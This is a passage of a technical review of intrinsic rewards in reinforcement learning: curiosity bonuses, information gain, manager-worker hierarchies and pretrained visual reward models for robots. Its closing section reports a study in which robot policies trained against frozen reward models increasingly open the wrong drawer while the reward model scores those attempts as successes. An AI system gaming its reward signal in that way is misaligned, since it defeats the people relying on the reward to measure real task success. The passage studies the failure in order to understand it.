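The score of 400 in the table is worse than the score with no curiosity. Researchers usually illustrate the cause with a television. Suppose each pixel on the screen is 0 or 1 at random. The best possible forecast is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, and more practice cannot reduce it. A screen of 1,000 pixels therefore produces a reward of 250 at every step. The reward from predictable things, such as a door that always opens the same way, shrinks as the model learns, so the television becomes more attractive to the agent by comparison.

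Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world itself. A curiosity reward is meant to reflect only epistemic uncertainty. Prediction error reflects both, along with errors that arise because the model is too simple for its task or badly trained.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the randomness came from a setting that made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, so an agent near the edge of a room could not know whether one more step would take it into the next. The agent with the next-state reward ended up oscillating between two rooms. Only the prediction problem had been changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of prediction problem caused the failure.

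In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after a long time.

### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

ICM was designed to solve this problem, and it solves one version of it. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, ICM still reached a perfect score in the maze, while the pixel-predicting version did much worse. The noise didn't help identify the agent's action, so the encoder could discard it.

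The television in the maze was different because the agent could change the channel. An inverse model can identify the action "change channel" only by detecting that the picture changed, so its features must include something about the picture. The next picture is still unpredictable. When Burda and colleagues tested ICM's features in that maze, learning slowed with them too.

The features can also leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted them to cover things that the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. But if the agent's own movement is enough to identify its action, the inverse model can work without information about the vehicle, so the features may omit it.

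### Rewarding learning progress

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, proposed rewarding the improvement in a prediction instead of its error. If a television's picture is unpredictable, the prediction error stays large and never improves, so the television should produce no reward. Improvement is hard to measure, however, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues still knew of no computationally feasible way to do it.

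One way around the difficulty is to measure progress on a few broad skills. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated robot arm on several types of goal, such as reaching a point, pushing a cube and stacking two cubes. Here the reward itself was ordinary, and depended on whether the arm achieved the goal. Learning progress decided which type of goal to practise. For each type, the agent compared its success rate C over its last l self-tests with its rate over the l tests before that:

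LP = C(now) − C(l tests ago)

With N types of goal, it chose type i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε)|LPᵢ| / Σⱼ|LPⱼ|

Suppose there are four types with progress of 0, 0.3, −0.1 and 0, and ε is 0.4. The agent practises them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.1. The third type gets extra practice because the formula uses the absolute value of progress, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting.

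When Colas and colleagues shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training, the agent needed 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of its earlier performance, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose goals at random. It also wasted less time on goals involving cubes it couldn't reach, and this advantage grew with the number of impossible goals. But progress is close to zero both for skills the agent has mastered and for skills it cannot yet begin to learn, so the agent needs the random choices ε provides. The estimate of progress also lags, and the agent keeps practising some skills after it has mastered them.

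Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use progress as the reward itself. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, has a dynamics model that predicts the next observation and a second network that predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

r = (expected log error before the update) − (actual log error after it)

If the expected error for opening a door was 0.08 and the actual error is now 0.04, the reward is ln 2 (about 0.69). For a television, the expected and actual errors are about equal, so the reward averages zero. Using the old model's actual error on a single observation would be simpler, but Hou and colleagues prove that the reward can then be negative even when the model has learned something.

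Hou and colleagues also prove that their reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information, and otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which slightly overstates the result, because a lower bound does not guarantee that the more informative of two observations gets the higher reward. The proof also assumes noise with a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and they acknowledge that they can't easily say what happens without that assumption.

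The experiments are more persuasive. In one, each agent controlled a car on a hill and could take an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. The table shows the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
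| Error in inverse-model features, as in ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

ICM's features lost the most, as expected when the agent itself triggers the noise. RND also did worse, although its target is not random, probably because a source of random observations keeps supplying inputs that the predictor has never seen. Learning progress held up best, but without noise it explored less than ICM's features or model disagreement. In a 3D maze, it was the best method in both noisy conditions and slightly behind the leader in the clean one. Learning progress is therefore the better choice only when there is noise to avoid.

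### Rewarding information gain

Information gain approaches the same goal through probability theory. The model keeps a probability for each possible setting of its parameters φ, which describe how the environment works. The reward is the drop in its uncertainty about φ after a new observation:

IG = H(φ before the observation) − H(φ after it)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose one of two buttons opens a door and the model gives each a probability of one half, so its entropy is 1 bit. Pressing either button shows which one opens the door, so the reward is 1 bit for the first press and zero for every later press. Tossing a fair coin whose odds the model has already learned also gives no reward, even though half of all guesses about the outcome are wrong.

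Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis proved in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this reward fades to zero as data accumulate, and that the learner's value estimates then converge on those of the original task. Two of the main conditions are that the environment adds Gaussian noise of constant variance and that the model's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth. The proof therefore does not cover models too simple to represent their environment.

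The fading can also be very slow. For one standard kind of model, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of input dimensions and α a smoothness parameter. With α = 2 and a million observations, and ignoring constants, the rate is 0.01 for two dimensions but still about 0.48 for 34, which is roughly how many a simulated walking robot has.

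Exact information gain is expensive, since the model has to revise all its beliefs after every step. Caron and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, a group of separate models, and calculate the gain that they expect from an action:

expected gain ≈ (entropy of the average forecast) − (average entropy of the forecasts)

If two models both give a coin even odds, each forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and so does their average, so the expected gain is zero. If one model is sure that a corridor leads left and the other is sure that it leads right, each forecast has zero entropy but their average has 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1 bit and the agent should explore the corridor.

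In a hill-climbing task with noisy movement, this quantity fell towards zero as the ensemble trained, while prediction error and forecast entropy levelled off well above it. But with constant noise, a learner rewarded with it only for steps it had taken never solved the task within 1,000 steps. When Caron and colleagues then let the learner practise on simulated runs in the learned models, up to 100 steps ahead, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with constant noise and in 18 of 20 when the noise varied with position and speed. With forecast entropy as the reward, it succeeded in 10 and 8 attempts respectively. In separate maze tasks, planning without the curiosity reward helped little, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining the two.

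How well this works depends on the approximation. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, a simpler measure of disagreement, the variance of the models' predictions, led to a one-third loss of coverage under noise. The experiments in both 2025 papers used games and simulated control tasks. None tested a language model or a large pretrained world model, where maintaining several copies or tracking beliefs about every parameter would take far more computing resources.

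### A reward that wears off

A curiosity reward is non-stationary by design, because it has to shrink for the learner to move on. ICM's reward changes as the forward model improves and as the features shift during encoder training. RND's target stays fixed, so its reward changes only as the predictor improves.

The effect is easiest to see in a count-based bonus, which needs no neural network. The learner receives a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, such as a room. Suppose it estimates the room's value by averaging all the bonuses it has received there.

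| Visit | Bonus | Learner's estimate after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Now suppose a second room always gives a task reward of 0.3. The bonus in the first room drops below 0.3 on the 12th visit, so the learner should switch then. But its estimate for the first room still includes the large early bonuses and stays above 0.3 until after the 35th visit. The learner makes 24 extra visits, although every reward it received was correct when it arrived. Weighting recent bonuses more heavily would shorten the delay without removing it. In a longer task the error also spreads, because the learner overvalues every state that leads to the first room.

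Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, describe the same problem in practice. Old bonuses persist in the value estimates, so agents explore too much and can get stuck moving between neighbouring states. Morere and Ramos therefore learn two value functions, Q for the task and U for exploration, and choose actions by Q + κU. Setting κ to zero stops exploration at once and leaves an estimate of the task's value that the bonuses haven't affected. However, U still has to follow a moving target. The evidence for separating the two values is also mixed. Burda and colleagues gave RND separate value estimates for the two rewards and expected an improvement, but saw none when both rewards stopped at the end of each game. They kept the split because it let the curiosity reward carry over from one game to the next.

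A fading reward can even make a learner's existing policy worse. Pathak and colleagues trained their *Mario* agent from the first level further on the third, again with curiosity alone. Its average distance on the third level fell from 319 before this training to 98 afterwards. The agent had reached a point it could not pass, the reward had dropped to almost nothing, and further updates on that weak signal gradually ruined the policy.

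### Showing the learner how the bonus is computed

The learner with the two rooms goes wrong partly because its input doesn't include n, so it can't distinguish a visit that earns a bonus of 1.0 from a later visit to the same room that earns 0.25. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) introduces SOFE, a method that adds this missing information to the input. The first and 16th visits to a room then count as different states, each with a fixed bonus. This makes the reward stationary, so a single policy can in principle be optimal for it.

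The added input is the set of numbers that fully determine the bonus. For a count-based bonus, these are the visit counts for the whole map. SOFE also works with E3B, a method that extends counting to images. E3B turns each observation into a list of features, ψ, and adds up the products of these features over an episode in a matrix C. Its bonus, ψᵀC⁻¹ψ, is large when an observation's features differ from those already seen. SOFE gives the policy either C or its diagonal. The drawback is that the policy has a much larger set of states to learn about, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect neural networks to handle many states better than a changing reward.

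SOFE mostly helped. In mazes without a goal, agents with SOFE generally explored more of the maze than agents with the same bonus alone. In a maze whose goal takes 75 coordinated actions to reach, three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only with SOFE. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have tracked the counts without SOFE, but it still did better when given them. In a maze game with new layouts and graphics in every episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE.

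A further test shows that the agents use the counts. When the researchers gave trained agents false counts that marked every location but one as already visited, the agents headed straight for that one.

The comparison with DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, is less clear. On DeepSea, a grid task that gets harder as the grid grows, SOFE scored higher than DeRL on the three largest grids when both methods used Q-learning, with 0.42 against 0.10 on the largest. It scored lower on a smaller grid, 0.78 against 0.95, and often scored lower with the other two learning algorithms. The scores also varied widely between runs.

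SOFE is hardest to apply to the designs at the start of this section. In ICM and RND, the bonus depends on all the weights of a network that is still training, and there are far too many weights to add to a policy's input. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give compact statistics for counts, for E3B and for a bonus based on a bell curve fitted to the visited states, but none for prediction error.

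## How do learned features become goals for another module?

A curiosity reward draws a learner towards unfamiliar states without favouring any particular one. Many tasks need more specific direction because they require steps in a certain order, such as fetching a key before going to a locked door. In a manager-worker hierarchy, the manager module picks the next goal and the worker module receives a reward for achieving it. The manager learns from the task reward and usually picks a new goal only every few steps, while the worker chooses an action at every step.

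Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced feudal reinforcement learning in 1993. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that each level specifies what the level below must achieve but not how. In many later versions, the goal is a vector in the latent space of a learned encoder. The reward for the lower level, or worker, then depends on two learned parts: the upper level, or manager, which picks the goal, and the encoder, which determines how close the worker is to it.

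### How the worker's reward is computed

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used directions as goals. Their manager encodes the screen of a video game as a latent state z and outputs a direction g in the same space. The worker's intrinsic reward at step t measures how well the latent state has followed the last k goals:

r = (1/k) Σᵢ cos(z_t − z_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i = 1 to k

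Here k was 10, and cos is the cosine measure from Murphy's example of images and sentences. It depends on the direction of the movement but not on the distance covered. If the latent state moves from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the movement is (3, 4), so a goal of (0, 1) gives a cosine of 0.8 and a goal of (0, −1) gives −0.8.

When the return is higher than the manager predicted, the manager shifts its goal towards the direction in which the latent state moved in the k steps after it set that goal. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked the worker's gradients from reaching the manager because goals trained with those gradients would be internal numbers with no meaning as directions.

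In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while a network without a hierarchy took more than 300 million. It went on to reach 2,600 points. A year later, random network distillation scored higher without a hierarchy. Two of the goals the system learned in the first room, a ladder and the key, matched places that other researchers had picked by hand. Versions that used fixed target points as goals instead of directions did clearly worse. But the worker also received the task reward, which makes it harder to tell how much the manager contributed.

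Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learned latent space. In their system, HIRO, the goal g is a desired change in the robot's own position and joint angles, and the worker's reward is the negative distance that remains:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

Suppose a robot at (2, 0) receives the goal (5, 0), so its target is (7, 0). If it steps to (3, 0), its reward is −4 and the goal becomes (4, 0), which keeps the target in the same place. The researchers tested a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", on four tasks. They then replaced parts of HIRO with their own versions of the earlier design's components.

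| Task | HIRO | With learned latent goals | With cosine rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather apples, avoid bombs (score) | 3.02 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Ant Maze: walk round a U-shaped corridor | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Ant Push: push a block out of the way | 92% | 0% | 6% |
| Ant Fall: push a block into a gap and cross it | 66% | 0% | 7% |

Nachum and colleagues credit the raw coordinates, which give the worker a useful reward from the first step, before the manager has learned anything.

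Raw coordinates don't help a robot that has only a camera. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, a system that returned to learned goals but took them from a world model, a network that encodes camera images and predicts how they will change. Each latent state has 1,024 numbers, far too many for a manager to choose well, so a second network, the goal autoencoder, compresses each state into eight symbols with eight possible values each. Every eight steps the manager picks a combination of symbols, and the autoencoder's decoder expands it into a full latent goal g.

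The worker's reward is a modified cosine,

r = (g · z′) / m²,

where g · z′ is the sum of the products of matching components and m is the length of the longer of the two lists. An ordinary cosine ignores length, so the worker could stay near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny move is enough to point in any direction. If the goal is (6, 8), the state (0.03, 0.04) has a perfect cosine of 1 but a modified reward of only 0.005. The worker receives the full reward of 1 only when both direction and length match.

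Director solved four mazes with a walking robot that saw only through its own camera and earned a task reward only while touching the target. An agent with the same kind of world model but no hierarchy solved only the smallest maze. Because Director's worker received no task reward, these results are better evidence for the manager's contribution than the 2017 results. The decoder can also turn goals back into pictures, which in one maze showed a coloured wall at a turning point, then the target object, then the wall behind it.

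Adding a world model at each level also risks model exploitation, where the agent finds actions that earn more reward in the model's predictions than in reality. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level stack in which the upper model works in longer time steps and its states correspond to goals in the lower one. The system made decisions across both levels but did not outperform standard methods. The main obstacle was model exploitation at the upper level.

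### The worker changes under the manager

While both modules are learning, the same goal leads to different results at different times. A goal five metres away may be useless in the first hour of training, because the robot falls over, but work well in the tenth. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) compares this to a manager and a worker whose shared vocabulary keeps changing in meaning.

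As a result, the manager may give up on good goals too early. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) expected managers to undervalue goals that workers had not yet learned to reach. In one of their tasks, a manager that could not move saw which of 12 landmarks was the right one, and a worker that could move had to rely on the manager's choice. They trained the worker alone for the first tenth of the run and made the manager keep each goal for eight steps. The pair did much better than two standard methods that gave both agents the task reward. Ahilan and Dayan also recommend hierarchies without loops, since two agents that set each other's rewards could create a disastrous feedback cycle.

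Training the worker first and then freezing it would eliminate the problem. When Nachum and colleagues tried this, it helped in the apple-gathering task but hurt in the harder navigation tasks, where the robot needed new skills in places it reached only later.

HIRO instead corrects the manager's records. The manager learns from stored experience to save data, and each record contains the goal, the worker's actions and the task reward that followed. Suppose the manager once set a goal five metres east and the poorly trained worker moved one metre. The current worker would move all five, so the old record is misleading. HIRO replaces the old goal with one that would make the current worker repeat the old actions, in this case probably "one metre east". It tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change that occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the candidate for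 which the current worker's actions come closest to the recorded ones.

Training without this correction worked surprisingly well on the easier tasks but fell behind on Ant Push and Ant Fall. A simpler method, hindsight relabelling, replaces the goal with the state the worker reached, as if the worker had succeeded. In a U-shaped ant maze, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that both methods sped up learning and that HIRO-style correction did better. Hindsight relabelling also hides the worker's failures from the manager, which may then choose impossible goals. Systems that use it therefore leave some failures in the records and penalise the manager for them.

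Relabelling alone does not make the manager's stored experience stationary when parts of the environment move on their own. Suppose a platform arrives at a ledge at step 20 and, early in training, the worker takes exactly 20 steps to get there. When the worker improves and takes only 12, it arrives before the platform, and a plan that used to work fails. In Gürtler and colleagues' method, HiTS, the manager specifies both the goal and the number of steps until the worker should reach it. They prove that this, combined with hindsight relabelling, makes the manager's stored experience fully stationary if the moving parts of the environment evolve independently of the agent.

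In a platform game, HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time, compared with about 40% for hindsight relabelling alone. The proof's condition is strict and excludes tasks like tennis, where the racket is useful only because it affects the ball. HiTS still works in such tasks if contacts are rare and the manager can time its goals to match them. For example, a simulated robot arm learned to return about 40% of balls to a target area. HiTS also penalises failures, which brings back a little of the instability that the proof excludes.

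Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, asked how unstable the manager's problem can become. Let d be the largest change, after one update of the worker, in the probabilities of where it ends up k steps after receiving a goal. Their bound is

d ≤ √(2kε) · (b√c / f)^(2k),

where ε limits the change in the worker's policy, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. The highest and lowest probabilities of any action are b and f, and c is the highest probability of any transition in the environment. If the worker hardly changes, neither does the manager's problem.

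The bound is almost useless as a numerical guarantee, though. With k = 10, ε = 0.0001, c = 1 and b only twice f, the bound is about 47,000, but d can never exceed 1. The exponential factor comes from the method of proof. KL divergences add up over the k steps to at most kε, and Pinsker's inequality then gives d ≤ √(kε/2), or about 0.02 in this example. The manager's problem is much more stable than the published formula implies, as long as each update to the worker is small.

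Kreidieh and colleagues train the manager to maximise its own return plus λ times the worker's. The manager also receives gradients through the worker, which indicate which goals would be easier to achieve. In the apple-gathering task, this method raised the best return from 3.04 to 4.10, and the worker's policy changed less between updates. λ has to stay small (0.005 to 0.02 in their main experiments) because larger values slowed or stopped learning of the task.

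*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) rewards the manager for choosing goals with predictable results. An additional network predicts the distribution of places where the worker will be when the manager next chooses a goal. If a robot sent through a narrow doorway reaches position 4 half the time and otherwise stays stuck at 0, the variance of its position is 4. If a robot sent to a nearby junction ends up at 2.9 or 3.1 equally often, the variance is 0.01. The manager loses reward when the predicted variance rises from one goal to the next and gains reward when it falls. This is potential-based shaping, a form of bonus designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

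The manager can still choose any goal, but risky ones now carry a penalty. The table shows success rates after five million steps, averaged over five runs. HRAC is an earlier method that limits the manager to goals within a set number of steps.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37% | 6% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 19% | 13% | 18% |
| Ant Maze | 83% | 79% | 83% |

Only Ant Fall shows a clear gain, and HIRO's score there was far below the 66% that Nachum and colleagues reported after ten million steps in a different set-up. Predictability can also be a misleading proxy, because a robot that never moves is perfectly predictable. Srivastava and Jerath found no sign of this problem in Ant Push, where the robot ended up closer to its goals as training went on.

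### The encoder changes under both

None of these remedies deals with a changing encoder. HIRO and S3 set goals in raw coordinates, and Kreidieh and colleagues' bound covers only changes in the worker's policy. In a learned latent space, an encoder update can change what a goal means even if the manager and worker stay the same.

For example, suppose a robot is in a room, x metres east and y metres north of one corner. At first the encoder outputs z = (x, y). The manager sets the latent goal (2, 2). The reward is the negative of the distance from z to this goal, and the goal counts as reached when that distance is within 0.5. The robot stands at place A, where x = 2 and y = 2. Then one training update changes the encoder's output to z = (x + 0.3y, y).

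| Place | Code before | Reward before | Code after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x = 2, y = 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | (2.6, 2) | −0.6 |
| B: x = 1.4, y = 2 | (1.4, 2) | −0.6 | (2, 2) | 0 |

The robot has not moved, but after the update it no longer counts as having reached its goal. Place B, 60 centimetres to the west, now gets the perfect score. The worker has to unlearn a habit that used to be correct, and a manager that had learned to choose (2, 2) now sends the robot to the wrong place. Any rewards stored before the update are also out of date.

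If the system stores the goal as a camera image taken at A, it can encode the image again after each update. The goal then becomes (2.6, 2), and the robot at A has still reached it. Other distances can still change. A place one metre south of A was 1 away from the goal before the update and is about 1.04 away after it. Encoding again also doesn't help a manager that outputs latent numbers directly, because those goals have no image to encode.

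Directions are less sensitive to the update in this example. A step north has a cosine of 1 with the goal (0, 1) before the update and about 0.96 after it. An update that adds the same amount to every code has no effect on directions if the system encodes both ends of each movement with the same version of the encoder. An update that rotates the latent space would still change what every direction means.

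Drift may have contributed to the zeros for learned goals in HIRO's table, but its effect can't be separated from that of lacking an early reward in that experiment. Director shows that a hierarchy can work with a changing encoder. All of its parts train at the same time, but its encoder learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards, and receives no gradients from the goal autoencoder. The worker receives the expanded goal, not the manager's eight symbols, so a change in what the symbols mean does not directly affect it. Both policies also train on new sequences generated by the world model, which mostly avoids the problem of outdated records. The world model's own latent space can still drift, and Hafner and colleagues describe the worker as only approximately decoupled from the goal autoencoder.

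### Goals given as pictures

A goal image can also come from a person, who might show a robot a photograph of a tidy table. Nair, Pong and colleagues developed a well-known version, RIG, in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018). An autoencoder learns to compress camera images into short codes and to reconstruct the images from them. The reward is the negative distance between the code e(s′) of the current image and the code e(g) of the goal image:

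r = −‖e(s′) − e(g)‖

For practice, the system generates its own goals by sampling codes from the autoencoder, so nobody has to supply an image for every attempt.

The weakness of this reward is that an autoencoder learns whatever helps it reproduce images, and an object's size in the image may not match its importance. Suppose a robot arm has to push a small puck. The arm fills much of the image, so the code might contain the arm's position in centimetres but the puck's position divided by ten. If the goal has the arm at 10 cm and the puck at 30 cm, its code is (10, 3).

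| Outcome | Code | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arm at 10, puck still at 10 | (10, 1) | −2 |
| Arm at 15, puck at 30 | (15, 3) | −5 |

The robot gets more reward for putting its arm in the right place and leaving the puck 20 centimetres from its target than for moving the puck exactly to the target. The same mismatch between reward and task can affect visual reward models pretrained on large image and video collections.

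Distance can mislead even when every feature has the right weight. Two points on either side of a thin wall are close together, but the walk between them may be long. HIRO's raw coordinates have this problem too. In a U-shaped corridor, a worker rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the far end would press against the wall, so the manager has to learn to set a goal at the bend first. A system with a single fixed goal image has no manager to set intermediate goals.

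### Skills that a classifier can recognise

A worker can also learn useful behaviour before anyone has set a task. DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), gives the worker a randomly chosen skill number n at the start of each episode. A classifier sees the states that the worker visits and tries to work out the number. The reward is

r = ln q(n | s′) − ln p(n),

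where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct number and p is the chance of picking that number in the first place. The formula has the same form as the reward in Li and colleagues' digit task, except that the worker now creates the differences that the classifier has to recognise.

The evaluator and the learner improve together here. If skill 3 happens to drift left a little more often than the others, the classifier begins to associate the left side with skill 3, and the worker then earns more by going left whenever its number is 3. Srivastava and Jerath explain the information theory behind such methods. They maximise the information that the skill and the resulting state share,

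I = H(state) − H(state | skill),

which is high when the skills together cover many states but each one leads to a predictable result. S3's variance penalty targets only the second term.

However, the reward does not require skills to be useful. An agent that learned eight ways of standing still, each a few centimetres from the next, would receive the maximum reward if the classifier could tell them apart.

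### Subtasks that keep the task reward

Another weakness of rewards for reaching a goal or being recognisable is that they ignore penalties in the task reward along the way. A worker rewarded only for reaching a doorway will take the shortest route even if it crosses dangerous ground. Two earlier experiments suggest that this hurts performance. Vezhnevets and colleagues' system did worse when its worker received only the goal reward, and Director improved when its worker also received the task reward.

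Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the task reward part of every subtask. Each subtask produces an option, which is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. The agent represents a state by features xᵢ(s), and its value estimate V(s) is the sum of the features multiplied by learned weights wᵢ. The subtask for feature i is to collect as much of the original reward as possible and then stop somewhere with a high stopping value:

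stopping value = V(s) + (Wᵢ − wᵢ) · xᵢ(s)

The bonus weight Wᵢ is one of the higher values that wᵢ takes over time. Suppose a feature equals 1 in a hallway, its current weight is 0.5, and the hallway's estimated value is 0.5. If the bonus weight is 1, stopping in the hallway earns a bonus of 0.5, for a total of 1.0, while stopping anywhere without the feature earns no bonus. The agent thus learns in advance how to reach the hallway for times when being there is worth more than usual. A feature whose weight never changes doesn't need a subtask, because the agent can learn its value once.

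In the first test, an agent had to get from one room to another through a hallway, and the first room had a region where each step gave a reward of −1. The reward-respecting option went around this region, while an option trained to reach the hallway by the shortest path went through it. The agent then learned a model of where each option leads and how much reward it collects, and used the model to plan. Compared with planning with single steps alone, planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option and slower with the shortest-path option.

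The size of the bonus can change which path is better. Suppose the shortcut reaches the hallway in 8 steps with a penalty of 3, while the detour takes 12 steps with no penalty. With a discount of 0.99, arriving four steps earlier is worth about 0.04 if the bonus is 1, so the detour is better. If the bonus is 100, arriving earlier is worth about 3.6, so the shortcut is better. Sutton and colleagues saw the same change in their experiment. With a bonus weight of 100, the option took the shortest path. With a weight of 10, its behaviour was in between, though planning remained efficient.

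A later experiment compared four kinds of options in a larger world with four rooms, where a third of all moves went in the wrong direction. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options and then eigenoptions, which follow the layout of the environment and ignore the task reward. Options from the option-critic method came last, although that method learns from the task reward alone. It had learned good behaviour only in the states it usually visited, and the planner needed good options everywhere. Respecting the task reward is therefore not enough to make an option useful. Planning with single steps was slow at first but ended up slightly ahead of planning with any kind of option, so options sped up planning but did not improve the final result.

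These worlds were small enough to give each location its own feature, and the researchers themselves chose the hallways as subgoals. In larger problems the agent would have to find its own features. Sutton and colleagues sketch such a system in their closing discussion and call it Oak, for "Options and Knowledge". Sutton presented OaK in 2025 as a general architecture for agents that learn from experience. The agent constructs features, turns some of them into reward-respecting subtasks, learns an option and a model for each, and plans with the models. The features that prove useful in planning then influence which features it constructs next. The 2022 experiments ran the steps one after another with fixed features, so they did not test what happens when the subtasks' rewards change along with the features.

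## What do robot policies learn from pretrained visual reward models?

In a simulator, a program can score a robot's attempt by reading how far a drawer has moved. In a real kitchen, somebody has to watch the robot or fit sensors for every new task. A visual reward model replaces the observer or sensors with a network that scores camera images against a written instruction. Developers train the network beforehand and then freeze it, so that they can use it for many tasks. Rewards based on distance to a goal image can be higher for a well-placed arm than for a well-placed puck, and visual reward models have a similar weakness that is harder to notice.

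### Similarity, progress and success

The simplest visual reward is the one in Murphy's example, the similarity between the codes of an image and a sentence. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, started from CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions, and trained it further on about 90,000 video clips of people working in kitchens. One part of the training matches a clip's last frame with the clip's description, by contrastive learning as in MineCLIP. Another part makes each frame's similarity to the last frame rise as the clip goes on, which CLIP's own training on still images does not do. LIV builds on an earlier method that rewards the change in similarity S from one image to the next:

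r = S(next image, goal) − S(current image, goal)

If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.26, the robot receives a reward of 0.06, and it loses the same amount if it undoes the step. LIV often gave sensible scores to videos of robots, although there were no robots in the kitchen clips it was trained on.

A single image can be ambiguous. A gripper above a cup may be about to grasp it or may have just dropped it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that the raw scores of frozen general-purpose models are not calibrated measures of progress and often need rescaling or a threshold before they can serve as rewards.

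Newer reward models predict either progress (a number that rises as the robot nears completion) or success (the probability that the robot has finished) from a video. Most are built from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Developers have few examples of failure to train them on, because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure from successful videos by swapping in an instruction that the video does not fulfil or by cutting the video off early. The resulting training set has 45,000 episodes with progress scores from 1 to 5. On a test of 2,831 episodes checked by people, the paper's two models ranked first and fourth out of 22, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. In simulation, more accurate reward models also led to better policies, with a correlation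 of 0.83.

For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. For an expert demonstration, the progress label is the share of time elapsed, so the sixth of eight frames gets 0.75. That rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, so Robometer also learns from pairs of videos by predicting which one fulfils the instruction better. Some pairs compare a success with a failure, some include a video of a different task, and some include a video that runs partly backwards. Compared with those of the best earlier models, Robometer's scores had a 14% higher rank correlation with the correct order of attempts and were 32% better at telling successes from weaker attempts.

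### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a pretrained visual reward model. They used a diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of arm movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The policy-gradient algorithm PPO adjusted all 252 million parameters of the denoising network over 5,040 practice attempts, while the reward model stayed frozen. They judged the results from the simulator's record of positions and contacts, which the reward model never received.

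The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and an attempt succeeded if the drawer opened at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. As a control, other copies of the policy trained with the same algorithm and budget on a ground-truth reward, the distance the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

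| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure, +1.6, has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so there may have been no change. Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. The runs differed only in the reward, so it must have caused the extra wrong-object failures.

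The published method adds up progress scores and ends an attempt once the predicted success probability passes 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, the probability passed this threshold in 73% of successful attempts and in 89% of failures involving the wrong object.

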